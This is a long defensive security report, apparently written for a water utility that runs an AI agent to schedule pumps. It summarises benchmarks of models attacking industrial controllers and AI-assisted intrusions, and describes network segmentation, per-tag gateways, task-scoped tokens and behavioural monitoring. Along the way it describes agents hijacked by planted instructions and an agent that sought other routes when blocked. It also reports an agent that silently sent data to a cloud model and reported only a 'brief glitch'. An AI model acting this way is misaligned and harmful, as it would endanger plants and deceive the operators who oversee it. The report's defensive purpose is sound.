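None of these incidents shows an agent damaging a physical plant. The agents in the AISI and OpenAI cases had also been assigned to hack something, unlike an agent that schedules pumps. The more relevant finding for a utility is that some agents looked for another method when the intended one seemed blocked. Suppose an operator asks the agent to fill the reservoir by six o'clock while one pump is out of service, and the remaining pumps can't meet the target. The agent should report this. If its account also lets it change alarm limits or valve positions, it might try those instead. The operator might then see a series of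 refused calls followed by a different kind of call, or might see only that the reservoir was full on time.

AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". For the utility, this means removing the agent's access to the alarm limits, because telling it to leave them alone may not be enough.

### What a hostile agent can do with a controller

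*PLCBench*, an August 2026 study by researchers at three universities in China and Britain, tested whether an agent that can reach a PLC over the network can cause lasting physical harm. In its hardware-in-the-loop setup, commercial PLCs from four manufacturers controlled tanks and heaters simulated on a computer. The PLCs received simulated sensor readings and sent back real commands, so an attack could succeed without breaking anything.

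The researchers gave each agent the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings from the process. They did not tell it which protocol the PLC used, which tags mattered or how the control program worked. The agent had an hour and at most 100 actions. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state, such as a tank more than 85 percent full, for 30 continuous seconds. Fixed rules applied to independent recordings determined the result, so an agent's own claim of success did not count.

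Before the tests, the researchers confirmed that each process stayed safe for an hour when nobody interfered and that a prepared script could reach the harmful state. They then ran five models three times on each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs. Agents reached the goal in 75 runs, or 31.3 percent.

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Rate | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 | Combinations with three successes |
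|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 79.2% | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 31.3% | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 18.8% | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 16.7% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 10.4% | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 produced half of the successes, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to how any particular model performs. The researchers also counted a model's refusal to attack as a failure, so a model with a low rate may still be able to carry out the attacks. OpenAI has since released newer models.

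In 98 of the 165 failed runs, the agent never read valid data from the PLC, almost always because it could not work out how to communicate with one of two more difficult PLC models. In another 62, it changed a value that the process used but could not maintain the harmful state for long enough. The remaining 5 runs failed between these two stages. Agents that could read from a PLC could nearly always write to it too, because the researchers had deliberately left these PLCs writable.

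An attacker who takes over a plant's own agent would avoid the first difficulty, because that agent already has a working connection and a list of tags. The better comparison is therefore the 137 runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, of which 75 (54.7 percent) succeeded. The plant's agent would probably also have better readings. In a separate comparison on two of the PLCs, giving agents more information about the state of the process raised the success rate after a relevant change from 44.2 to 64.0 percent. The data that helps an agent control the process would also help an attacker who took it over, which is a reason to keep detailed readings and write permission in separate accounts where possible.

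The simulated plants had automatic protection, but it covered mainly the extremes. In the single-tank process, the harmful range began at 85 percent full, but forced recovery began only at 90 percent. In 25 of the 34 runs where agents changed a relevant value, they kept the tank above 85 percent for the required 30 seconds. Goals that involved several tanks were harder. In the four-tank process, one tank had to stay very full while another stayed about half full, and agents managed this in 11 of 33 such runs. When engineers set limits, they can check for combinations of values that look ordinary individually but would be harmful together.

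*PLCBench* shows what an agent can do with an exposed, writable controller, but it does not estimate how often attacks on working plants would succeed. The tests included no operators who could respond and no independent safety system, and they did not measure damage to equipment. At a real plant, an agent that experimented with settings for half an hour might well set off an alarm. The paper also proposes defences, which the researchers have not yet tested.

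### Getting from the office network to the controller

A hostile agent on the internet or in the office network first has to reach the PLC. AISI tests this with "Cooling Tower", a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that neither GPT-5.5 nor an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete it. Both got stuck on the ordinary IT steps before reaching the control system. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in *PLCBench*, where the agent could reach the PLC from the start, so the network in front of the controller may have been a greater obstacle for it than the controller itself.

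In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the "Cooling Tower" range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Because the improvement came from an update to an existing model, a utility cannot judge the threat only by watching for new model names. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and the tests begin after the attacker has gained network access. AISI says its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

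Booz Allen's mock factory was more realistic in some ways, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a network divided into zones. The models received only the networks' address ranges. They achieved all eight goals Booz Allen set, and in the last test one of them took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, while a technician at the water utility needs 90 minutes to reach the pumps.

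The models paused for a person's approval before any physical action, so they did not operate machinery autonomously. Help Net Security also reports that firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged their activity, though the models often found another way. A setting on one device blocked a remote motor start in one run. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, so basic precautions would have removed much of what they used. The article does not give the number of attempts, so "eight out of eight" is not a success rate.

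Planning alone is easier to test, and the results vary widely. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best US model succeeded in 5.2 percent of attempts and the best foreign one in 36.2 percent. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have, so a plan that Frenos counted as successful might still fail at a real plant.

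### AI in real intrusions

In an AI-assisted attack between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into the office network of the company that supplies water and drainage to the Monterrey area in Mexico. The industrial security company Dragos examined 350 files and other traces from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models analysed stolen data. OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 for analysis and summaries, and banned the accounts.

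The intruder seems to have had no plan to attack a control system. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude recognised by itself that one system was connected to the utility's operations and might be a critical target. The intruder then tried to get into the control network and failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had compromised it. The models pointed the intruder towards the plant but invented no new techniques against control systems. Other utilities could face the same risk if an ordinary data thief gets into their office network.

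In August 2026, US agencies warned of a wider campaign against Siemens S7 controllers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to break into exposed PLCs and to build tools that look like legitimate monitoring software. The agencies believe the attackers were mainly studying their targets to prepare for later disruption. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes them as calling the campaign "an active threat". Neither account names a plant that the AI-generated scripts damaged. Such a tool could be especially hard to notice at a utility whose own agent reads PLC data all day, so the utility should know exactly which machine its agent connects from.

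In the same period, attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. According to Help Net Security, nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

Serious physical damage has been rare partly because attackers need to understand the process as well as gain access. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer understood refrigeration well enough to destroy the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, in ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, the code meant to change the chlorine and pressure was unfinished.

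*PLCBench* suggests that agents could weaken the protection a plant gets from an attacker's ignorance of its process, because the agents worked out during the attack which values mattered and how the process responded. The simulated processes were simple, and the agents could disturb them without consequences. A refrigeration plant or a water network is more complicated, and a failed experiment there could alert the staff. Even so, a utility cannot count on an attacker's ignorance for long, especially if the attacker gains control of an agent that already has the plant's manuals, tag list and operating history.

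## Dividing the network and placing the agent in it

An agent's reach is everything its identity and network position allow it to read or change. In the water utility's first design, the agent logs in to SCADA with an operator's permissions. The control network behind the firewall is flat, so any machine on it can connect to any other. The agent can therefore write to all 1,200 writable tags, although it needs only six for its task. Dividing the network reduces what an attacker gains by deceiving the agent or taking it over.

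### Zones and conduits

The usual method comes from ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems from the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It divides the network into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security needs, and links them through controlled connections called conduits. IEC bases the grouping on risk, so two servers in the same rack may belong in different zones if an attack on one would do far more harm.

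In part 3-2 of the series, ISA (2020) requires a plant to define the system under consideration, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each, set a target security level for each, document the result and, finally, get the asset owner's approval. Defining the system is easy to get wrong with an agent because several of the agent's parts are outside the plant. If the utility draws the boundary around only its own machines, it leaves out the conduits to the hosted model, the forecast supplier and the vendor's support staff.

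Each conduit then needs rules for which traffic it carries and rules for what an authenticated user may do through it, as *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) explains. A firewall that lets the agent's server connect to SCADA controls only the traffic, so the agent could still write to any tag its account allows. Someone still has to write both sets of rules, because a target security level does not specify them.

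The Purdue levels are a reasonable starting point for the zones. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) describes a buffer zone between the office and the plant, often called level 3.5 or the industrial demilitarised zone, through which all traffic between the two must pass. The paper treats the levels as a baseline because some modern connections do not follow them. For example, companies that manage many small generators and batteries communicate with them over the internet, bypassing the grid operator's boundaries.

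Old equipment can have its own zone. The industrial testbed in *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) has separate zones for the enterprise, the buffer, the shop floor and legacy devices, and each connects to the rest through a single conduit. The utility could put its oldest PLCs in a similar zone.

The agent should be in a separate zone from the software that enforces its limits, because rules governing its writes offer no protection if it can edit them.

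### Four places for the agent

An operator can run the agent at any of four places in the network. The delays below are rough and apply only to the data. They exclude the model's response time, which is often several seconds wherever the model runs.

| Placement | Data available | Delay | Exposure | Reach if an attacker takes over the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Exported plant data, work orders, prices | Minutes to hours | Email, web browsing and stolen office accounts | Office systems and any path the agent has into the plant |
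| Buffer zone | Recent copies of plant data, selected office data | Seconds to minutes | Only the connections that two sets of firewall rules allow | Neighbouring servers and the permitted writes |
| Supervisory level | Live tags, alarms and history | Seconds | Harder to reach from outside, but close to other control systems | Potentially every tag that SCADA can write |
| Beside the controller | Detailed signals from one machine | Milliseconds | Few connections, but staff may find it hard to update and monitor | That controller, and perhaps others connected to it |

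Placing the agent where it gets more current data thus also gives it greater access to the plant. A language model would still be too slow to do the controller's job if it ran beside the controller, because the model itself causes most of the delay.

Du and colleagues recommend running agents on computers with direct access to the instrument controls, usually on an isolated private network, because this makes them simpler to operate. That suits an X-ray instrument, where the agent may need each image before choosing the next one.

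The utility's agent plans pumping hours ahead. In five minutes, the town uses about 42 cubic metres of water, less than 1 percent of the reservoir's capacity. Five-minute-old data is therefore almost as useful as live data, so the buffer zone is the best place for the agent.

Buffer zones often contain other servers, including the jump host, a tightly controlled machine through which engineers and vendors log in to the plant. An attacker who took over the agent could try to break into the jump host and use its much wider access. The utility should therefore give the agent a separate zone within the buffer, with no connection to the jump host.

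### The parts of a sound layout

The agent should read from a copy of the plant's data. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the control network. At the utility, the historian sends new values every minute to a data store in the buffer zone. The agent queries that store, so even thousands of queries would not slow down SCADA.

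A data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction, can protect this path. It typically has a light source on the plant side and a light detector on the other. Because the outer side has no light source, it cannot send anything back through the diode, even if a firewall rule is wrong. The diode does not check the data, however, so a false level reading still passes through.

A read-only agent needs no other connection to the plant. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes an attack detector connected this way. The detector receives a copy of the traffic passing through the buffer zone and has no write path to the controllers, so it cannot delay or alter a command. According to the paper, an automatic response to the detector's alerts would need its own hazard assessment. The same applies to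 an advisory agent if someone later connects its output to the pumps.

An agent that changes settings needs a connection into the plant network, so traffic can no longer flow only outward. The utility should limit the agent to a single write path through a gateway that checks each request before passing it to SCADA. A single path makes the rules easier to review and gives staff one place to cut the agent off. However, the gateway is also a new target, and a vulnerability in it can give unrestricted access to the devices behind it (*Prezta*, 2026). The gateway therefore needs prompt security updates, and SCADA should apply its own permissions to whatever the gateway sends.

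The firewall should block every direct route from the agent to the PLCs and safety systems, but this may not isolate a PLC completely. *Industrial Ouroboros* (2025) describes how an attacker who can communicate with one PLC may reach another through it, even when no network route leads to the second PLC. The utility therefore needs to list the connections between its PLCs as well as those between its networks.

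The firewall should also block outbound connections from the utility's agent, except to the model provider and the forecast service, which the agent has to contact. This would make it harder for an attacker to send plant data to an unknown server or download more tools. The agents in the AISI exercise could act against real organisations because they had open internet access.

Finally, each zone should keep working when its connections fail. CISA and its partners make this self-sufficiency a guiding principle of OT segmentation. If the link to the model goes down, the pump PLC should keep running on its own schedule.

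A small utility can afford basic network segmentation. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), which covers greenhouses and indoor farms, recommends at least four separate networks. It estimates $300 to $500 for the hardware to run an open-source firewall and $200 to $600 for a suitable switch. One of each would cost $500 to $1,100, excluding setup labor. The paper suggests one-way devices only for larger operations.

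### A hosted model or one on site

With a hosted model, plant data has to leave the site. CISA and its partners advise against sharing sensitive data with models that outside parties control. They single out engineering data, such as network diagrams and control logic, because it stays useful to an attacker for years. The utility can reduce the exposure by sending the reservoir level and expected demand without site names, network addresses or diagrams.

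Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, measured this exposure in a home-automation testbed with lights, switches and sensors. A ten-minute session of 280 local operations sent no data to outside addresses, while ten comparable calls to a cloud service sent 64,981 bytes to three addresses. However, the testbed's agents also called cloud models over the internet, so the zero seems to cover only the traffic that controlled the devices, and the comparison favours the local design.

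In their second test, which is more useful to a plant, Zhan and colleagues sent one agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its local model could handle. The agent's software switched to a cloud model and sent the data there without alerting anyone. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and its messages to the other devices looked normal. The researchers found the switch by capturing network traffic. An attacker could cause the same leak by overloading the local model.

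Du and colleagues want any such switch to be visible to the user or to require a person's approval. The utility can also enforce this at the firewall. If the outbound rules do not list a cloud provider, the switch fails with an error and the data stays on site.

An on-site model also keeps working during an internet outage and changes only when the utility updates it. However, many utilities could run only a small open model, and in the tests on industrial documents, such models were far easier to hijack than a hosted Claude model. The hosted model may therefore be safer for an agent that reads contractors' notes, but its resistance to hijacking matters less for an agent that reads only numbers. The write path should have the same limits whichever model the utility uses.

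### Permissions on individual tags

Microsegmentation divides a network into much smaller parts, each with its own access rules. The April 2026 guide from CISA and its partners gives three examples for OT: separating business units, separating control systems from safety systems, and setting read and write permissions on individual data points in PLCs and other control devices. Permissions on individual data points could let an agent read the chlorine concentration but not change the dose.

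Products that do this already exist. OPC Expert's *Configuring Granular Read/Write Access Control in OPC Security Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway for OPC, a widely used family of standards for exchanging industrial data. An administrator can set read, write and browse permissions for each user or certificate, down to individual items. The gateway can allow or deny access by default, with listed exceptions. An agent needs access denied by default, so that it cannot reach items added later until someone permits it. This is a vendor's description and does not show how well the product withstands attack.

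Particle accelerators are a better-documented case. Many run on EPICS, open-source control software whose process variables correspond to a plant's tags. Andrew, an EPICS developer at Argonne National Laboratory, explained in 2011 that a firewall can only pass or block EPICS traffic as a whole, whereas a gateway can give read-only access to variables.

The gateway described in *Gateway Users Guide* (Evans, 2005) typically runs on a computer with two network cards, one for the users' network and one for the controllers'. When a user's program requests a variable, the gateway checks the name against its list, opens its own connection to the controller and passes the value back. The user's program never connects to the controller and may not be able to reach it. The gateway can add restrictions to the controller's own rules but cannot override them.

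The Advanced Photon Source was already running about 60 of these gateways in the 2000s. The main one gave office staff read-only access, typically to between 10,000 and 30,000 variables on some 300 controllers. Each experimental team had its own gateway, which let the team read the accelerator's variables but write only to those of its own equipment.

Du and colleagues propose a dedicated gateway for agents at the same facility. It would expose a named set of variables, all read-only by default, and permit writes only to those a particular task requires. It could also log the agent's traffic separately and limit how fast the agent sends commands.

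The main advantage is that the gateway sits between the agent's computer and the control system. An agent might load a poisoned skill containing a script that opens its own connection to the controls. Limits in the agent's instructions or tools would not apply to that script, but the gateway would still refuse any write not on its list. Du and colleagues therefore consider the gateway the strongest place to separate reading from writing, with checks in the tools as a second layer. They have not yet tested the proposal with agents.

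This protection works only if the agent has no other route to the equipment. The facility's queue server, another safeguard, rejects an agent's write while a scan is running, but it cannot detect commands from a second program that connects to the equipment directly. An agent with such a connection could also bypass a gateway.

According to Evans, if the gateway software cannot reread its access rules, it falls back to its default settings instead of keeping the previous rules. Newer versions may behave differently, but a utility with any such gateway should test it by removing the rule file and checking that the gateway refuses all writes.

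Tag-level rules are most useful when a system has no natural internal boundaries. The accelerator itself has one control system with a few million channels, and every instrument depends on it. Du and colleagues report that agents there mostly have read-only access and can write only to listed channels, within a set range for each. The Advanced Light Source uses software with similar options, but *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* reports that an operator there must also approve every write.

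### The utility's reach before and after

In the new layout, the utility's agent runs in its own zone within the buffer. It reads from the copied data store, which a one-way device feeds, and receives work orders from the office. It can contact only the model provider and the forecast service. Its one path into the plant is a gateway that denies every write except to these six tags:

- start time for pump 1
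- stop time for pump 1
- start time for pump 2
- stop time for pump 2
- chlorine trim
- a counter that shows the agent is still running.

The reduction from 1,200 tags to six is 99.5 percent, but the risk does not fall by the same proportion. The six tags include the ones that control pumping and chlorine, so harmful values in them could still cause all four of the harms that the utility's engineers named. The effect on the threat table is as follows:

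| Path | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. False note raises the chlorine dose | Open | The agent may write the chlorine trim |
| 2. Stolen office password, pumps switched rapidly | Closed | Office accounts do not work in the plant, and the office has no route to the gateway |
| 3. False level reading keeps the pumps off | Open | The data store copies the false reading |
| 4. False forecast causes an overflow | Open | The forecast still reaches the agent, which may write the schedule |
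| 5. Stolen office password, pumps switched off | Closed | Same as path 2 |
| 6. Agent delays pumping to save money | Open | The agent may write the schedule |

Paths 2 and 5 are closed only to an intruder who starts with an office password. Someone who takes over the agent's server could still rewrite the start and stop times every minute and make the pumps switch on and off rapidly. Limiting how often the gateway accepts a new schedule would prevent this, as would setting a minimum running time in the PLC.

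The four open paths all use permitted tags, so stricter network rules cannot close them without removing part of the agent's job. The utility could remove the chlorine trim from the list, which would close path 1 and leave five tags. If the chemical savings are small, that is probably the better choice. Otherwise, the utility needs limits on the values themselves.

The new layout also protects the alarms. In the first design, a hijacked agent could have lowered the low-level alarm from 1,500 cubic metres to zero before stopping the pumps, and staff would have lost their 3 hours of warning. The agent can no longer write to the alarm limits, so the warning times in paths 4, 5 and 6 still hold even if the agent is hijacked.

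### How segmentation fails

CISA and its partners warn that segmentation is not foolproof. Someone can bridge an air gap, misconfigure a virtual network or write an access rule that is too loose. A typical mistake at the utility would be for an engineer installing the agent to temporarily allow all traffic from the buffer zone to the control network to find out why a connection fails, and then forget to remove the rule. The agent could then reach 1,200 tags again instead of the six shown on the diagram.

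Vendor links are easy to overlook because the plant's staff may not have installed them. A pump manufacturer might have fitted a mobile modem for remote support, or the agent's supplier might keep a permanent connection for updates. The guide notes that attackers have entered plants through unrestricted remote access of this kind. At a minimum, it calls for a way to limit and monitor what outside companies do. The utility could keep the agent supplier's access off except during agreed work.

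Shared directories can undo the separation even when the firewalls work. If the gateway's administrators log in with their office accounts, an intruder who steals one may be able to add tags to the list. The guide says a plant using Active Directory should have one entirely separate from the office's.

Some of these faults remain for years because nobody checks whether the isolation works. The guide recommends treating segmentation as a policy to enforce and validate continuously, not a one-time decision. After every network change, the utility could log in to the agent's server and try actions that should fail, such as connecting directly to SCADA, writing to a seventh tag or requesting an unlisted website. It should try them on a test system first, because a successful write to a live plant would change real equipment.

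The evidence that segmentation limits real intrusions is weaker than segmentation's reputation suggests. CISA and its partners call it one of the most effective controls in OT but give no measurements. The intruder in the Monterrey attack never got into the control network, but the published accounts do not establish which defence was responsible. In Booz Allen's mock factory, the AI models reached the control zone even though the network was divided into zones.

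None of these cases compares the same plant with and without segmentation, so they cannot show how much segmentation reduces the risk. The utility can still verify its own layout. If the gateway blocks writes to the other 1,194 tags and there is no other route to them, a hijacked agent cannot change them, whichever model it runs on.

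## Identity and permission for each action

The gateway in the water utility's new layout stops an intruder who has only an office password, but not a hijacked agent, because the agent's requests come from the right machine with the right credentials.

### Why a valid identity is not enough

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this threat the "hijacked authorized agent". Authentication keeps out agents without valid credentials, and authorisation limits an agent to what its owner may do. A hijacked agent passes both checks because the attacker only uses permissions the agent already has.

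Their study concerns shared supercomputers, where an agent usually inherits all of its user's permissions. Suppose a researcher with access to three projects starts an agent to analyse data for one of them. An attacker who has hidden an instruction in the header of an astronomy file can get the agent to copy data from the other two projects without breaking any access rule. The agent can then send that data out in its requests to the hosted model, over an encrypted connection that the site has to allow. Data could leave the utility the same way, because its firewall must let the agent contact its model provider.

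An access check only establishes that the agent may use the gateway. The utility also needs to check whether the agent may write to this tag, for this task, at this moment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this second check "action control". It divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Access control covers only the data, while action control covers the other three when the agent acts.

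### One tool call from request to record

Suppose an operator asks the utility's agent at 21:00 to plan the night's pumping. The agent decides pump 1 should start at 04:30 instead of 05:00 and makes a tool call to change the start time.

The agent and the gateway first prove their identities to each other by each presenting a certificate and proving that they hold the matching private key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own keys and an entry in a register of approved agents, and systems to refuse any key that is not in the register. They also advise regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, which would expose any agent installed without approval. If the utility's scheduling and maintenance agents shared a key, staff could not tell from the log which of them had acted, or block one without blocking the other.

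The certificate identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. The operator's request therefore causes an identity server to issue a token, a signed statement of what the agent may do for this task:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pump scheduler, with its key's fingerprint | A thief who copies the token also needs the key |
| Requested by | Duty operator | The agent can do no more than the operator may do |
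| Task | Plan tonight's pumping | The log links each write to a request |
| Permitted writes | Start and stop times of pumps 1 and 2 | The agent cannot change the chlorine trim |
| Expiry | 21:15 | A stolen token works for 15 minutes at most |

The gateway allows the agent six tags in total, but this token allows only four. If a false maintenance note leads the agent to try to raise the chlorine dose while it is planning pumping, the gateway blocks the write. This closes the most urgent attack path in the threat table during scheduling tasks, but the path stays open whenever the agent's task is to adjust the chlorine.

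A hijacked agent must not be able to request a token with broader permissions. The utility can prevent this by having engineers approve a fixed list of tasks and letting only an operator start one. The agencies also want to stop agents from changing their own privileges. If one agent passes part of its authority to another, the agencies want that grant to expire and the system to record the whole chain of grants. For example, the scheduling agent might give the maintenance agent permission to read pump 2's status for one minute.

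The key also does not prove that the agent's software is intact. For that, the agencies recommend attestation, in which the agent proves that it is running the expected code. In a common design, a security chip records a fingerprint of each program as the machine loads it. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, and a verifier compares them with those of the approved versions. This would detect that an intruder had replaced the program that sends tool calls, but not a prompt injection, which leaves the code unchanged. The utility's chip also cannot measure a model that runs on a provider's servers. Staff have to approve new fingerprints after every legitimate update, or the agent will lose its access.

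The gateway, which is the policy enforcement point, now sends the request to the policy decision point. The utility's rules might allow a write only if all of these conditions hold:

- The register lists the agent's key.
- The attestation is recent and matches the approved software.
- The token is still valid and includes this tag.
- The operator named in the token is on duty.
- Nobody has put the pump into maintenance mode.
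- The agent has not already changed the schedule more than twice in the past hour.

If the decision point approves, the gateway itself writes 04:30 to the tag, so the agent never holds an open connection to SCADA. The approval covers only this write. If a technician puts pump 1 into maintenance mode at 21:05, the gateway refuses the agent's next change to it, even though the token is valid for another ten minutes. A system that checked only at the start of the session would allow that change.

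Finally, the gateway records the agent, the operator, the task, the old and new values, and the rule that decided the outcome. It records refusals in the same way, since a series of them may be the first sign of a hijacking. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs and want a person to review any request to delete log records.

None of these steps establishes that 04:30 is a safe time to start the pump, which is the job of the command gate.

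### The confused deputy

Clear delegation also helps against the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker uses an agent's permissions. In the agencies' example of how this can develop, a company lets a procurement agent manage purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output.

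An attacker who takes over a minor tool can use carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments without anyone noticing for some time.

One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have permission for it. When the water utility's agent works for a clerk who may only read reports, the agent may only read reports. A request from the clerk to change the pump schedule would fail, and the log would record the clerk as the requester.

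This remedy might not have helped the procurement company. The attacker acted through a tool, so the agent may still have been working for a manager authorized to approve payments. Limiting each token to a specific task would have been more useful. A token for answering a supplier's question about delivery would not permit payments, and a token for paying an invoice could specify the supplier and the amount. The agencies also suggest giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". With these roles, the agent that reads suppliers' messages could not make payments.

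### Monitoring behaviour between checks

An agent can also do things that never pass through the gateway, such as opening files on its own server. Li and colleagues built AEGIS to monitor these actions. Before a task starts, AEGIS stores a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that the task requires. A probe in the operating system records each file the agent opens, each connection it makes and each program it starts. Once a second, AEGIS compares this record with the profile, and can slow the agent down, remove its file access, suspend it, or stop it and revoke its credentials. Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation.

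They tested AEGIS against four attacks they had designed: a poisoned data file, hostile text that another user's job left in a shared folder, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. It detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of half a second. The four simpler defences they compared it with each detected at most two of the attacks. In a separate test, AEGIS missed the compromised tool unless it also searched for known injection phrases. It raised no false alarms over 42 ordinary actions, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

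The half-second delay matters more in a plant than on a supercomputer. Between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before AEGIS detected the attacks, a negligible loss from a large scientific dataset, but a command to stop a pump can be shorter than 50 bytes. Behavioural attestation could help the utility detect a hijacked agent and cut it off, but only a check before each write can block the first harmful command.

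### Conditions in a plant

The April 2026 guide from CISA and its partners rules out a direct connection between the IT and OT identity systems, so the utility's agent needs two identities, one for reading work orders in the office and one for using the gateway. The server that issues its tokens belongs on the OT side. When the utility retires the agent, staff must remove it from both systems.

In many control rooms, everyone on a shift also shares one operator account. "Duty operator" in the token could mean any of several people, which weakens the record. The guide allows shared accounts on existing equipment if the plant has other safeguards, such as physical controls and a procedure for employees who leave. It suggests managing these accounts, and eventually replacing them, with a credential vault, which stores passwords and changes them regularly.

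Old PLCs cannot check a token. Several common control protocols, including Modbus and DNP3, have secure versions, but plants often leave the security features off to make equipment easier to connect. Where a device can't authenticate anyone, CISA and its partners recommend compensating with broad role-based permissions, network segmentation, independent monitoring and physical safeguards. A plant can also send the old protocol through an encrypted tunnel to a gateway near the device. Identity is not verified beyond that gateway, so the plant has to protect the cable between the gateway and the device with a locked cabinet.

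Expired certificates can cause failures. The guide describes digital signatures as generally safer than full encryption in OT, because a device can still read an unencrypted message after the certificate has expired. The utility could therefore block the agent's writes when a certificate expires but only raise an alarm for a reservoir level reading, so that operators could still see the level.

Emergency access has to work even when the identity system fails. At the utility, a failure should stop the agent without stopping the operator. If the decision point goes down, the gateway blocks all the agent's writes and the pumps continue on the PLC's own schedule. An operator can still stop a pump without a token, either through SCADA or with a switch beside the pump.

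The utility also needs break-glass accounts for engineers who have to get into a locked system. CISA and its partners want plants to define and document in advance the procedures for using them. The utility should keep the credentials where the agent's software cannot read them, such as in a sealed envelope in the control room, and any use should trigger an alarm. Staff should practise with the identity server switched off, since that is when they are most likely to need the accounts.

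The guide also recommends giving people privileged access only when they need it and for a limited time, but warns that they must get it promptly. If engineers have to wait an hour for permission during a fault, they may set up an unofficial connection for next time, which an attacker could also use.

### Where NIST's work stands

NIST's main zero-trust standards do not specifically cover AI agents. A 2023 supplement, SP 800-207A, extended them to cloud applications. Li and colleagues note that it also put more emphasis on the identity of running software.

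In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents, based on its general catalogue of controls. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents and asked for comments. Both were early proposals that imposed no requirements. The agencies' May 2026 guidance still referred readers to NIST's general documents on zero trust and AI risk, not to a standard for agent identity. A utility should check for newer drafts before writing any of this into a contract.

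### Fixed rules or a language model as the decision point

The utility's conditions for a write are fixed rules that ordinary software can check. Some researchers want language models to make these decisions instead. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a decision point that uses language models for a simulated military network of drones, sensors and command servers.

One agent receives each request and consults up to eight specialists, all running on the same Llama 3.1 model with different instructions and policy documents. The specialists for identity, certificates and threats can each veto a request. If none does, other specialists assess matters such as the state of the device and whether policy allows the access. Each specialist *i* gives a trust score *s* and its confidence *c* in that score, both between 0 and 1. The system then calculates a weighted average:

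T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The system allows the request if T reaches a threshold, such as 0.85 for a classified network. The formula is fixed, but the scores and confidences it uses are the models' estimates. Suppose the identity, threat and device specialists all give a score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70. The policy specialist gives a score of only 0.2 for whether the requester may use the resource, with a confidence of 0.3. T is then 2.41 / 2.65 = 0.91, so the system allows the request despite the low policy score.

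The researchers tested the system on 160 synthetic requests, half of which it was supposed to allow. They also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules and ran those on the same requests.

| | Fixed rules | Agentic-ZTA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 160 (100%) | 152 (95.0%) |
| Bad requests allowed | 0 | 3 |
| Good requests refused | 0 | 5 |
| Time per decision | 0.7 milliseconds | 46 to 134 seconds |

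The paper's breakdown adds up to 78 bad and 82 good requests instead of 80 of each, but the accuracy is 95.0 percent either way.

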